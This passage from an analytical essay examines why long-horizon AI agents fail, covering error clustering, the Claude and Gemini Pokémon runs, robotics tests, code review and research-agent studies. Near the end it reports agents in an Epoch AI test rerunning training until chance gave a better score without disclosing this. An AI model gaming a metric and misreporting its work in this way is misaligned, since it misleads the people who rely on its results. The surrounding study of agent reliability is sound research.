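where c is the covariance, which is positive if the agent tends to get both steps right or both wrong. Their derivation shows that the number of mistakes varies more from run to run. But if the average number of mistakes stays the same and the mistakes bunch together in fewer runs, more runs have none.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science. In the software and computer-use runs, where every step was labeled, a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

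Suppose an agent gets 2% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 24% when it was wrong. Over a long run, about 2.6% of its steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, 46% of thirty-step runs would have no errors, but because they cluster, 55% have none.

Persistent errors reduce an agent's chance of success after its first mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered and solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The product model treats any mistake as final, so further mistakes don't lower the success rate it predicts. For a chain to fall below the product of its single-subtask rates, either the failures must be spread over more runs than they would be by chance, or a later subtask must be harder within the chain, as it was for the robot that came through the door facing the wrong way.

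A chain's measured success rate can be higher or lower than the product of its subtasks' success rates. Shared strengths and selective grading raise it, while bad handovers and lost information lower it. One chain can have both kinds of cause, and they may cancel out when the measured rate equals the product.

| Test | Source | Product predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty API subtasks, 19 models | Wan and colleagues | 41% | 74% |
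| Long tasks, Mistral Small 3.2 | Khanal and colleagues | 30% | 63% |
| Long tasks, Qwen3 30B | Khanal and colleagues | 33% | 22% |
| Door, then object, simulated robot | *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* | 89% | 71% |
| Eight web components, GPT-4o-mini | *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* | 92% | 46% |

### Where in a run failure begins

Comparing an agent's results on a chain with its results on the separate subtasks can show that something went wrong, but not where. To find out where, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, took web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run and made them longer, either by inserting extra required steps or by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini could therefore do nearly every part, although a single successful run doesn't prove that it could do so reliably.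 Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 24% of the web runs and 40% of the operating-system runs.

Success rates usually fell sharply over a narrow range of task lengths. In a simulation with two robot arms, the GPT model succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three levels. The model had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not detect and correct mistakes.

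A language model classified the causes of the failures. Planning errors were the most common, at 65% for GPT-5-mini and 47% for Claude. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that such errors often arise early and carry through the rest of the run, and that the turning point usually lasts only a few steps. They illustrate these turning points with short scenes written to show known patterns of failure. In one, an agent finds the total of a canceled order, $365.42, but decides to visit the video games category before reporting it. It keeps leaving the page until it runs out of steps.

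Wang, Wen and colleagues provide better evidence for early origins. Their 95 failed runs include those in which they placed the origin earlier than the human label. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came a median of two thirds of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received evidence against the mistake before they failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to a saved point would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the agent would have repeated the faulty plan or policy. Claude annotated the runs, so these figures depend on one model's judgment.

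The *APIFlow-Bench* result that most agents failed at the end is compatible with early origins, because the benchmark records which check an agent failed, and the agent may have gone wrong much earlier. The kind of task may matter too. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often recover from mistakes they haven't noticed, because test results and error messages reveal what their reasoning missed. Computer-use agents more often notice the mistake but get stuck. *APIFlow-Bench* gives helpful error messages for faulty calls, which may help agents correct early mistakes, but it doesn't alert them when their final answer card is wrong.

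### What an average hides

In *APIFlow-Bench*, the predicted and measured success rates for chains of two subtasks matched at 84%, but Wan and colleagues report that this was only because large differences in individual worlds canceled out in the average. On the twenty-subtask chains, the choice of world affected success more than the choice of model.

An average of 74% could come from nine jobs that each succeed about three times in four. A company could use an agent for all of them if it could check the results and retry. The same average could come from seven jobs that nearly always succeed and two that almost never do, which is close to what Wan and colleagues found. A company could then hand over the seven immediately, but retrying would help little with the other two. If a new model learned to deliver the answers in those two jobs, the average would rise to about 92% even if the other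 seven did not improve. The score on single subtasks, already 93%, would barely change.

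## Successive Claude models playing the same long game

From February 2025 to May 2026, one Claude model after another played the same very long game, Pokémon Red, on the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon. Benchmarks such as *APIFlow-Bench*, by contrast, test many models at one time on short tasks. The Claude models met mostly the same obstacles in the same order, and each got stuck somewhere until Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game.

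The series is a natural experiment on gating steps, made better by the fact that mistakes in the game are rarely final. If all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player loses half their money, returns to a healing station and can try again. Random errors therefore add steps but don't end the run, and only an obstacle that defeats the agent on nearly every try can stop it. But a stream can't run forever, and if it ends while the agent is stuck, it's unclear whether the agent would have got past the obstacle with more time.

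### The game and the harness

In Pokémon Red, which Nintendo released in 1996, the player walks through towns, roads and caves, catching creatures and training them in battles. To win, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, cross a cave named Victory Road and beat a last series of opponents. Much of the difficulty lies in finding things in the right order. For example, Victory Road contains boulders that only a Pokémon with the move Strength can push. The player gets Strength from a man in return for his lost gold teeth, which lie on the ground in a wildlife park, the Safari Zone. Players who report their times online take about 26 hours to finish.

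David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, began testing Claude on the game in 2024, on something of a whim, according to The Information. Claude 3.0 Sonnet couldn't get out of the first room, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did a little better. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Hershey put the game on a public stream.

*Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog post about the first version of the stream, describes a harness with three tools. One pressed the buttons, one walked the character to a chosen point on the screen, and one edited a knowledge base of notes, which the model needed because its working memory could hold only a recent stretch of the game. The harness also laid an overlay on the screenshots. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not make sense of the pixel art without the overlay.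 A second copy of Claude reviewed the notes and tried to break the first out of loops. Hershey kept the harness simple because he wanted to learn about the model and thought a better program for beating the game would be easy to write.

A step in this series is one round in which Claude looks at the screen, reasons (often for several paragraphs), and sends a command. In early 2025, 10,000 steps took about 40 hours.

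### Where the models got stuck

Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, was the first obstacle to hold Claude 3.7 Sonnet up for days. Claude took 78 hours to get through it in one run and about 69 in the next, or roughly 17,000 to 20,000 steps each time. In the second run, it got stuck because the road to the next town continues under the same name on both sides of the mountain, and Claude wrongly concluded that it could reach the town without going through the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave, it deliberately let its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back outside. It got through only after the second copy of Claude noticed the loop.

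Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that another run ended because Claude never realized it had to talk to a character named Bill. By late April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had played about 215,000 steps and had made little progress for weeks. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, written a few weeks after that model's release in late 2025, explains that the next four models (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the same place faster but got no further. They stopped at the same two obstacles, a criminal gang's hideout and the gym of a leader named Erika.

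Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps and eventually got past both obstacles. To enter Erika's gym, the player has to cut down a small tree. Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps circling the area, walked past the tree while it was in plain view, and tried to cut through the gym's roof. It then gave up and went to the hideout, where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, though its goal lay to the right. It stood beside those tiles dozens of times, seemed to notice them fewer than five times, and lost about 9,000 steps there. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost at once.

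Opus 4.5 needed just over 50,000 steps to get through the next obstacle, an office tower named Silph Co., compared with 29,000 for everything before it. It had to pick up a key card on the floor of a remote room, but it had come to treat items on the ground as worthless and often mistook them for people. It searched the same floors for weeks until it picked up the card for no obvious reason.

Viewers had dreaded the Safari Zone, where the player pays to enter and gets only 500 moves per visit. Opus 4.5 finished it in about 8,000 steps by searching systematically and keeping good notes. It left the gold teeth behind and had to return for them much later, but it used its notes to go straight to them.

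Opus 4.5 then spent 112,000 steps in a ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't keep track of which switch did what, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. Silph Co. and the mansion together account for about 70% of the first 230,000 steps. The rest of the game, including hundreds of battles and travel across most of the map, took far less time.

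Random slips can't explain such lopsided totals, but either a lasting weakness in the model or a wrong guess in its notes could. Every later attempt starts from the notes, so one piece of bad luck can become an error that the agent repeats for weeks. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that a single false assumption in a note could ruin progress for days, while a good note let Claude repeat a route almost as well as a person would. The 50,000 steps in Silph Co. may therefore reflect one unlucky belief about items as much as a limit on what Opus 4.5 could do. Another run of the same model might have picked up the card on its first visit.

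### The floor switches in Victory Road

Barriers block the way through Victory Road. To open one, the player has to push a boulder onto a switch, a small circle in the floor. The player can't pull boulders, so one careless push can leave a boulder stuck against a wall until the puzzle resets.

Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road after more than 200,000 steps and was still there at 230,000. It didn't recognize the switches, so it moved boulders without knowing where they should go. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 soon afterward, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.5 might eventually have got out of Victory Road, since it had got out of the mansion after 112,000 steps. One observer expected it to finish eventually if the stream had continued with that model.

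The evidence on Opus 4.6 is stronger. The model reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 had spent in Silph Co. alone. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every reachable tile. Later puzzles had more possible positions, so this search took longer each time. The model began to doubt that there was a switch, and it stayed in the cave for months.

Hershey had given Opus 4.7 a tool for enlarging part of the screen, very likely because its predecessors had missed the switches, but it could recognize them in the ordinary picture. It was still slow. On one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. It got through, lost narrowly to the final opponent, bought healing items, and won in May 2026.

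A viewer who had watched the earlier models closely disagreed that they were blind to the switches, so this may not be a clean case of a gating step with eyesight as the missing skill. According to the viewer, Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5 too, could see that one tile looked different from the others. Opus 4.6 sometimes guessed that the tile was a switch, but more often it took the tile for an item, which it had little interest in, or dismissed it as decoration. It rarely thought to look for the target before pushing the boulder, and when it did, it got distracted by ladders or went back to testing walls. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but it then deleted the note while tidying its files.

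If that account is right, Opus 4.6 had to see the tile, infer that the one odd tile in a boulder room is probably where the boulder goes, and remember this in the next room to get past the step that blocked it. It could do each of these some of the time. Children playing in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either, but by this stage of the game they remembered what an item looked like, and Opus 4.6 did not.

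### One improvement or many

People who followed the stream closely explained the victory in two ways, and the most detailed retrospective of the run contains both. One explanation is that Opus 4.7's sharper vision happened to be the last thing missing, though the model wasn't better than Opus 4.6 at everything. The other is that Claude had been getting better at remembering, navigating and escaping from loops for more than a year, without any great leap, and Opus 4.7 was the first model good enough at all of them.

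| Model | Furthest point reached | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 Sonnet | The first room | – |
| 3.7 Sonnet | The hideout and Erika's gym | Still there at about 215,000 |
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 (four models) | The hideout and Erika's gym | Reached it faster than 3.7 Sonnet |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | Over 200,000 to reach it |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to reach it |
| Opus 4.7 | The end | – |

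The furthest point reached in the game stayed the same from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, then jumped, stayed the same from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and jumped again. The number of steps needed to get there fell during both flat periods. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh of the steps Opus 4.5 had needed, although it got no further.

The models' notes also improved gradually. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and had ten files organized into folders, along with a list of lessons from its failures.

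The first view explains only why Opus 4.7 finished and Opus 4.6 did not, and vision is probably a large part of the reason. The second view fits the whole record better because it explains why the switches were the last obstacle. If Hershey had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ability to recognize floor switches and no other improvement, it would still have been walking in circles around Mt. Moon. The switches mattered only once general gains had let later models reach them.

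Small gains could also have produced a sudden result within Victory Road, which has four boulder puzzles that, according to viewers, reset when the player leaves the cave. Suppose a model solves each puzzle 30% of the time before it gets confused and leaves. It would solve all four in one visit less than 1% of the time. If it improved to 80% per puzzle, it would do so 41% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how a partial improvement in vision could have been enough for Opus 4.7 to turn months of failure into a victory.

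### What else changed between the runs

Hershey changed the harness fairly often as well as the model, sometimes making the game easier and sometimes harder, so the runs don't isolate the effect of the model. Before the Opus 4.5 run, he removed some prompts written for particular parts of the game. He also had the harness mark the hideout's arrow tiles as obstructions and wait for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. These two changes made the hideout easier than it had been for the models that got stuck there, though not trivial. At some point he also removed the second copy of Claude, along with general advice and hints about the pictures.

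For Opus 4.7, Hershey added the zoom tool and a tool that stores screenshots. The screenshot tool helped a little. In one town, Opus 4.7 walked past the healing station because its blue roof made it look like a shop, and a saved screenshot later helped it correct the mistake. Hershey also let the model send longer series of button presses in a single step. It can now run from Victory Road's many random battles in fewer steps, which leaves more room in its working memory for the puzzles.

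Opus 4.7's step counts can't be compared with those of earlier models because of the longer series. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Finishing the game is still an improvement, but nobody seems to have run an older model in the newer harness, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the model.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky. When earlier Claude models got confused or desperate, they often used Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, and lost their progress on the puzzles. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn it, and later threw it away to make room in its bag, which removed the temptation to do the same. This may not have been decisive, because Opus 4.7 wrote down its boulder solutions well enough to repeat them several times, so Dig might only have slowed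 it down.

The order of the obstacles also varied. Opus 4.7 tended to leave a dungeon for something else as soon as it ran into difficulty. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, couldn't work out where to use the key card, and solved the problem only when it came back later. Leaving helped there, but it wasted time in other places. For example, Opus 4.7 left a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up dark areas, which it didn't need because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

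Each model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had essentially one run, so a difference between two models could just reflect variation between runs. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Julian Bradshaw, April 2025) estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs per model and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models. For a rough idea of this variation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 17 attempts at the Safari Zone in its first run and 5 in its second, though the second run used a slightly later version of the model and a somewhat different prompt.

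Finally, every model has been trained on the many online guides to Pokémon Red. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported in June 2026 that a later model, Fable 5, had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of the same game, from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation tools. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an outsider's attempt to check this with a homemade harness and a Chinese translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. But its notes named an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game mentioned it, even though the instructions had told the model not to rely on what it remembered. In Pokémon Crystal, which the model seems to have learned less about in training, it spent 763 turns with the same harness without getting past one early road.

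These are single runs, and the first stopped soon after the first badge, but they suggest that the Claude series overstates how well the models would do in an unfamiliar world of the same size. Memory is a weaker explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, because the models remember the order of the towns and the names of the leaders but show little knowledge of how to solve a particular puzzle. For example, Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road even though the guides explain the switches.

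### How Gemini finished a year earlier

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the game, on May 2, 2025, a year before Claude did. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the effort. Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, had set up his own stream in March. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness as problems arose. The second, with a fixed harness, took 406.5 hours.

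Gemini was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, just as Claude was, so Zhang took information from the game's memory and gave it to Gemini as text. This included a map that filled in as Gemini explored and recorded what kind of tile each square was. For part of the game, Zhang removed the pictures altogether, and Gemini played about as well as before. Its success therefore owes little to vision, although many viewers thought poor vision was holding Claude back.

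Zhang's harness also had a pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini with instructions to work out a route through the map and check it. The pathfinder solved the hideout's arrow maze, which Gemini had failed to solve even after Zhang told it which floor to stay on. Claude's navigation tool could only go to places already on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a wall to something out of sight.

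In Victory Road, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles without special help and made slow progress on the other two. Zhang then added another copy of Gemini, prompted with how boulders move and how to check a solution, which solved some of the complex puzzles on the first try. Google's report describes the difficulty as a kind of trap, because on the third floor the player has to push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left, and the ladders and exits to the south are a distraction. Gemini got stuck in the same cave as Claude, but over planning a long detour rather than recognizing a tile, because the harness had changed which skill was the bottleneck.

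The boulder tool was the same Gemini model with a narrower job and a better explanation, which suggests that Gemini could already solve the puzzles and was failing because it had too much else to attend to. Even in the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't find long paths and often missed simpler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had false beliefs that no tool corrected. It spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in the remakes. In the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game, which seems to have prevented some of these errors.

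When somebody on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize all the public runs for not separating what the model could do from what its harness did for it. Their standard test covers the opening section of another game in the series, Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym. Without a harness, leading models completed about 0% of it. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. With a harness built for the game, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about two hours and 24 minutes on average, compared with an hour and 22 minutes for an average human player. The same models did much worse with general-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, because they lost track of their progress.

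A tool helps most when it replaces the skill the model lacks. In *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, an independent tester let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map to help them remember things like which door led where. The models stopped losing track of the healing station, but the overall benefit was marginal. A map that fills in as the model explores seems to help much more. GPT-5.1 had one when it finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. The first Gemini run on Pokémon Blue, a shorter game, took 106,505 steps.

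Gemini models later finished the game with weaker and weaker harnesses. Around March 2026, one finished without the map, the boulder tool or the ready-made pathfinder, although it could still write its own route-finding programs. Observers considered its harness comparable to Claude's. Google's models thus needed about ten more months to finish without most of the help Zhang had built. With comparable harnesses, Gemini's lead over Claude was about two months, rather than a year.

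## Robotics, software and research jobs judged as a whole

An agent either finishes a game like Pokémon Red or doesn't, but for most work somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be unusable to the people who maintain it.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude could help employees with no robotics background control a four-legged robot. Two teams, one with Claude and one without, had to connect to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor, write a program to steer it, track its path, detect a beach ball, and finally write a program that made the robot fetch the ball by itself. The researchers had first checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do all this alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

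Less than a year later, they gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Opus 4.7 needed 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The team with Claude had also completed a fifth task in 83 minutes, which Opus 4.7 did in about two and a half minutes.

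The agent still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it home, but controlled the push badly. The amateurs who got as far as writing such a program with Claude's help in 2025 had failed too, although with practice they could steer the robot by hand and nudge the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked, so the remaining step is possible.

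A gating step at the start of the job had disappeared in ten months, but another remained at the end. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. This is good evidence that general progress can remove a gating step without anybody working on that step.

The comparison doesn't show how connecting to the robot stopped being an obstacle. Anthropic released several models between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, and any of them may have been the first to connect. Because Opus 4.1 failed at that step in 2025, the comparison also doesn't show what it could have done alone afterward. It helped its team get more done on the later tasks, but a person was there to connect the robot. If the researchers had connected the robot for Opus 4.1 and let it continue alone, they would have learned whether it lacked one skill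 or several.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of successive models on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. A typical task was to put a plate on a stove, which requires the model to find the plate, move the arm to it, align the gripper, grasp the plate, carry it and set it down. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped objects much more often than Opus 4 and 4.1 had, but full success rates for all models were between 0% and 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest. It touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes, so ranking the two models by partial progress would have put them in the wrong order.

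When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that showed which object was under a point in the picture and how far away it was, the model's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Poor orientation was therefore a serious obstacle, but even with the cursor the model failed about two-thirds of the time.

An overall score can also stay flat while individual skills change a lot. On a set of eleven navigation tasks, the models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 scored about the same overall. But between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the score for noticing and correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, while the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. A job would have become much easier or much harder depending on which of these skills it required.

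Robotics has advanced since then. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the past year in which OpenAI's Astra beat specialized robot models at handling objects. The researchers also tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely when the scene was described to them, but with the robot they had to work out the scene themselves and often misunderstood it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate is a poor guide to normal use.

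### Code that passes its tests

Most software benchmarks grade an agent's code with automatic tests. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared this grading with a reviewer's judgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the maintainers' tests. The maintainers had completed the same tasks in 1.3 hours on average.

The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would suggest. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could not merge any of them, meaning accept them into the shared code, without substantial extra work.

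In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text at given positions without splitting an emoji. The function worked, but the agent had written too few tests and too little documentation, broken the formatting rules, and written new code where the project already had a function. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

From the percentages METR published, it is possible to work out how many of the 15 changes had each kind of defect.

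| Defect | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 2 | 7 |

The failures look much more like the product model than like a single gating step. If one weakness had blocked the agent, most of the changes would have shared one defect and had few others. Too few tests was the most common defect, found in 14 of the 15 changes, but every change had at least three of the five defects. Eliminating any two kinds of defect would therefore still have left nothing ready to merge. If the defects were independent, the rates in the table would leave only about one change in 4,600 free of all of them.

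The defects could still share a cause. An agent that never checks how the rest of a project is written would get the documentation, tests and formatting wrong together. METR notes that each problem might be easy to fix by pointing it out to the agent. But the prompt already told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, and 11 of the 15 changes had formatting errors anyway. The counts also rule out an occasional lapse, which would have left some changes nearly clean, but they fit a weakness present in every attempt.

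With only 15 attempts, none of them successful, the true share of mergeable changes could still be as high as 18%. METR's researchers, rather than the maintainers, reviewed the changes. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the harness was basic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also long out of date.

The unfinished work still had some value. METR estimated that the changes that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to make mergeable, a third of the time the maintainers needed for an average task. A person can finish the work, as in the economic models of the last human task, as long as reviewing the code doesn't take too long.

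Later agents have finished some software jobs. One harness running Claude Opus 4.6 built and shipped an iPhone app by itself. Agents are further from completing mixed office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

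Meanwhile, people who work with the models keep getting faster. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight.

### Two research papers that their judges rejected

A research project is harder to grade, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control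 them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has drifted away from the kind a model was built to handle.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and rented graphics processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their coauthors, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

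The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing nearly impossible to understand. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents' logs show that this began while they were choosing an approach. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the goal was out of reach. Both had started with ideas that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

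Both agents could consult a reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Retries help only if the attempts differ, and each round here revised the same paper. It is also unclear how good the reviewer was, because one that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

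Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to have been caused by one company's model or one faulty harness. However, the study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's leaders also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the reviews and most of the records for others to check.

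### Is research judgment one skill?

Kirgis and colleagues list five kinds of failure by the agents: poor judgment of what makes a result worth publishing, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and gradual neglect of instructions. Judgment therefore seems not to be the only thing that held the agents back. The paper's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause, and their suggestions include a lack of creativity, a fixation on early conclusions and faulty reasoning.

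Some of these failures look unrelated. Both agents using Opus 4.8 exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected their papers without review. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. A fix for overspending would not have helped the Opus agents.

The way the agents dropped their ideas is better evidence that a single missing skill held them back. After a failed experiment, a researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. The agents nearly always concluded that the idea was wrong. That could explain much of the rest, including the narrow findings, the unspent money and the failure to start again. The researchers had seen this in trial runs and added a rule that the agents should explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second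 copy of the model judged that they had done enough. The agents still stopped early, so the error was at least systematic.

A person could test this by making only that decision and leaving the rest to the agent. If the resulting paper were publishable, the decision would have been the gating step, but if it were still a clear reject, the agent would have lacked something else too.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment at Epoch AI that comes close to this for another step, coming up with the idea. They gave agents 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method and had no internet access. After the researchers adjusted for the extra time GPT-5.6 Sol's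 method took, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its result.

Newer models had evidently learned about the human method in training, so they no longer had to invent one, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reconstruction. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several discouraging experiments, much as the agents in the other study had done with their own ideas. Even when the researchers supplied the text of the paper, the result didn't match the original. Carrying out the method was therefore at least one more obstacle, besides coming up with it.

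Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. In the Epoch test, however, both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear. One possible reason for the difference is that the Epoch agents had a number to raise, while the others had to convince a reader. A person who delegates research to an agent that does this would have to check the results, which reduces the work the agent saves.

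Other tests also point to several weaknesses. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues found that research agents were impatient, managed resources badly and relied too much on standard patterns of reasoning. In *InnoGym*, Zhang and colleagues found that some agents came up with new approaches that weren't robust enough to improve the results much. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one. "Research judgment" probably covers several of these. If so, research agents are likely to improve in stages. But a single weakness may still be holding them back, since the habit of dropping ideas too early appeared in both studies and nobody has removed it to see which problems remain.

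### From no successes to every run

Some jobs change much more abruptly. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on the hardest of these networks, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault, and that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12.

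A single gating step could explain this jump, but so could many small improvements. If GPT-5.6 Sol had twelve attempts, its true chance of success could have been as high as 22%, and 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true chance as low as 76%. On a task of twenty equal steps, raising the reliability of each step from about 93% to just under 99% would be enough to go from 22% to 76%. So would raising the reliability of a single hard step from 22% to 76%. The true change was probably larger, but the totals can't show whether it came from one step or many. Telling these apart would require knowing whether GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs all ended at the same point.

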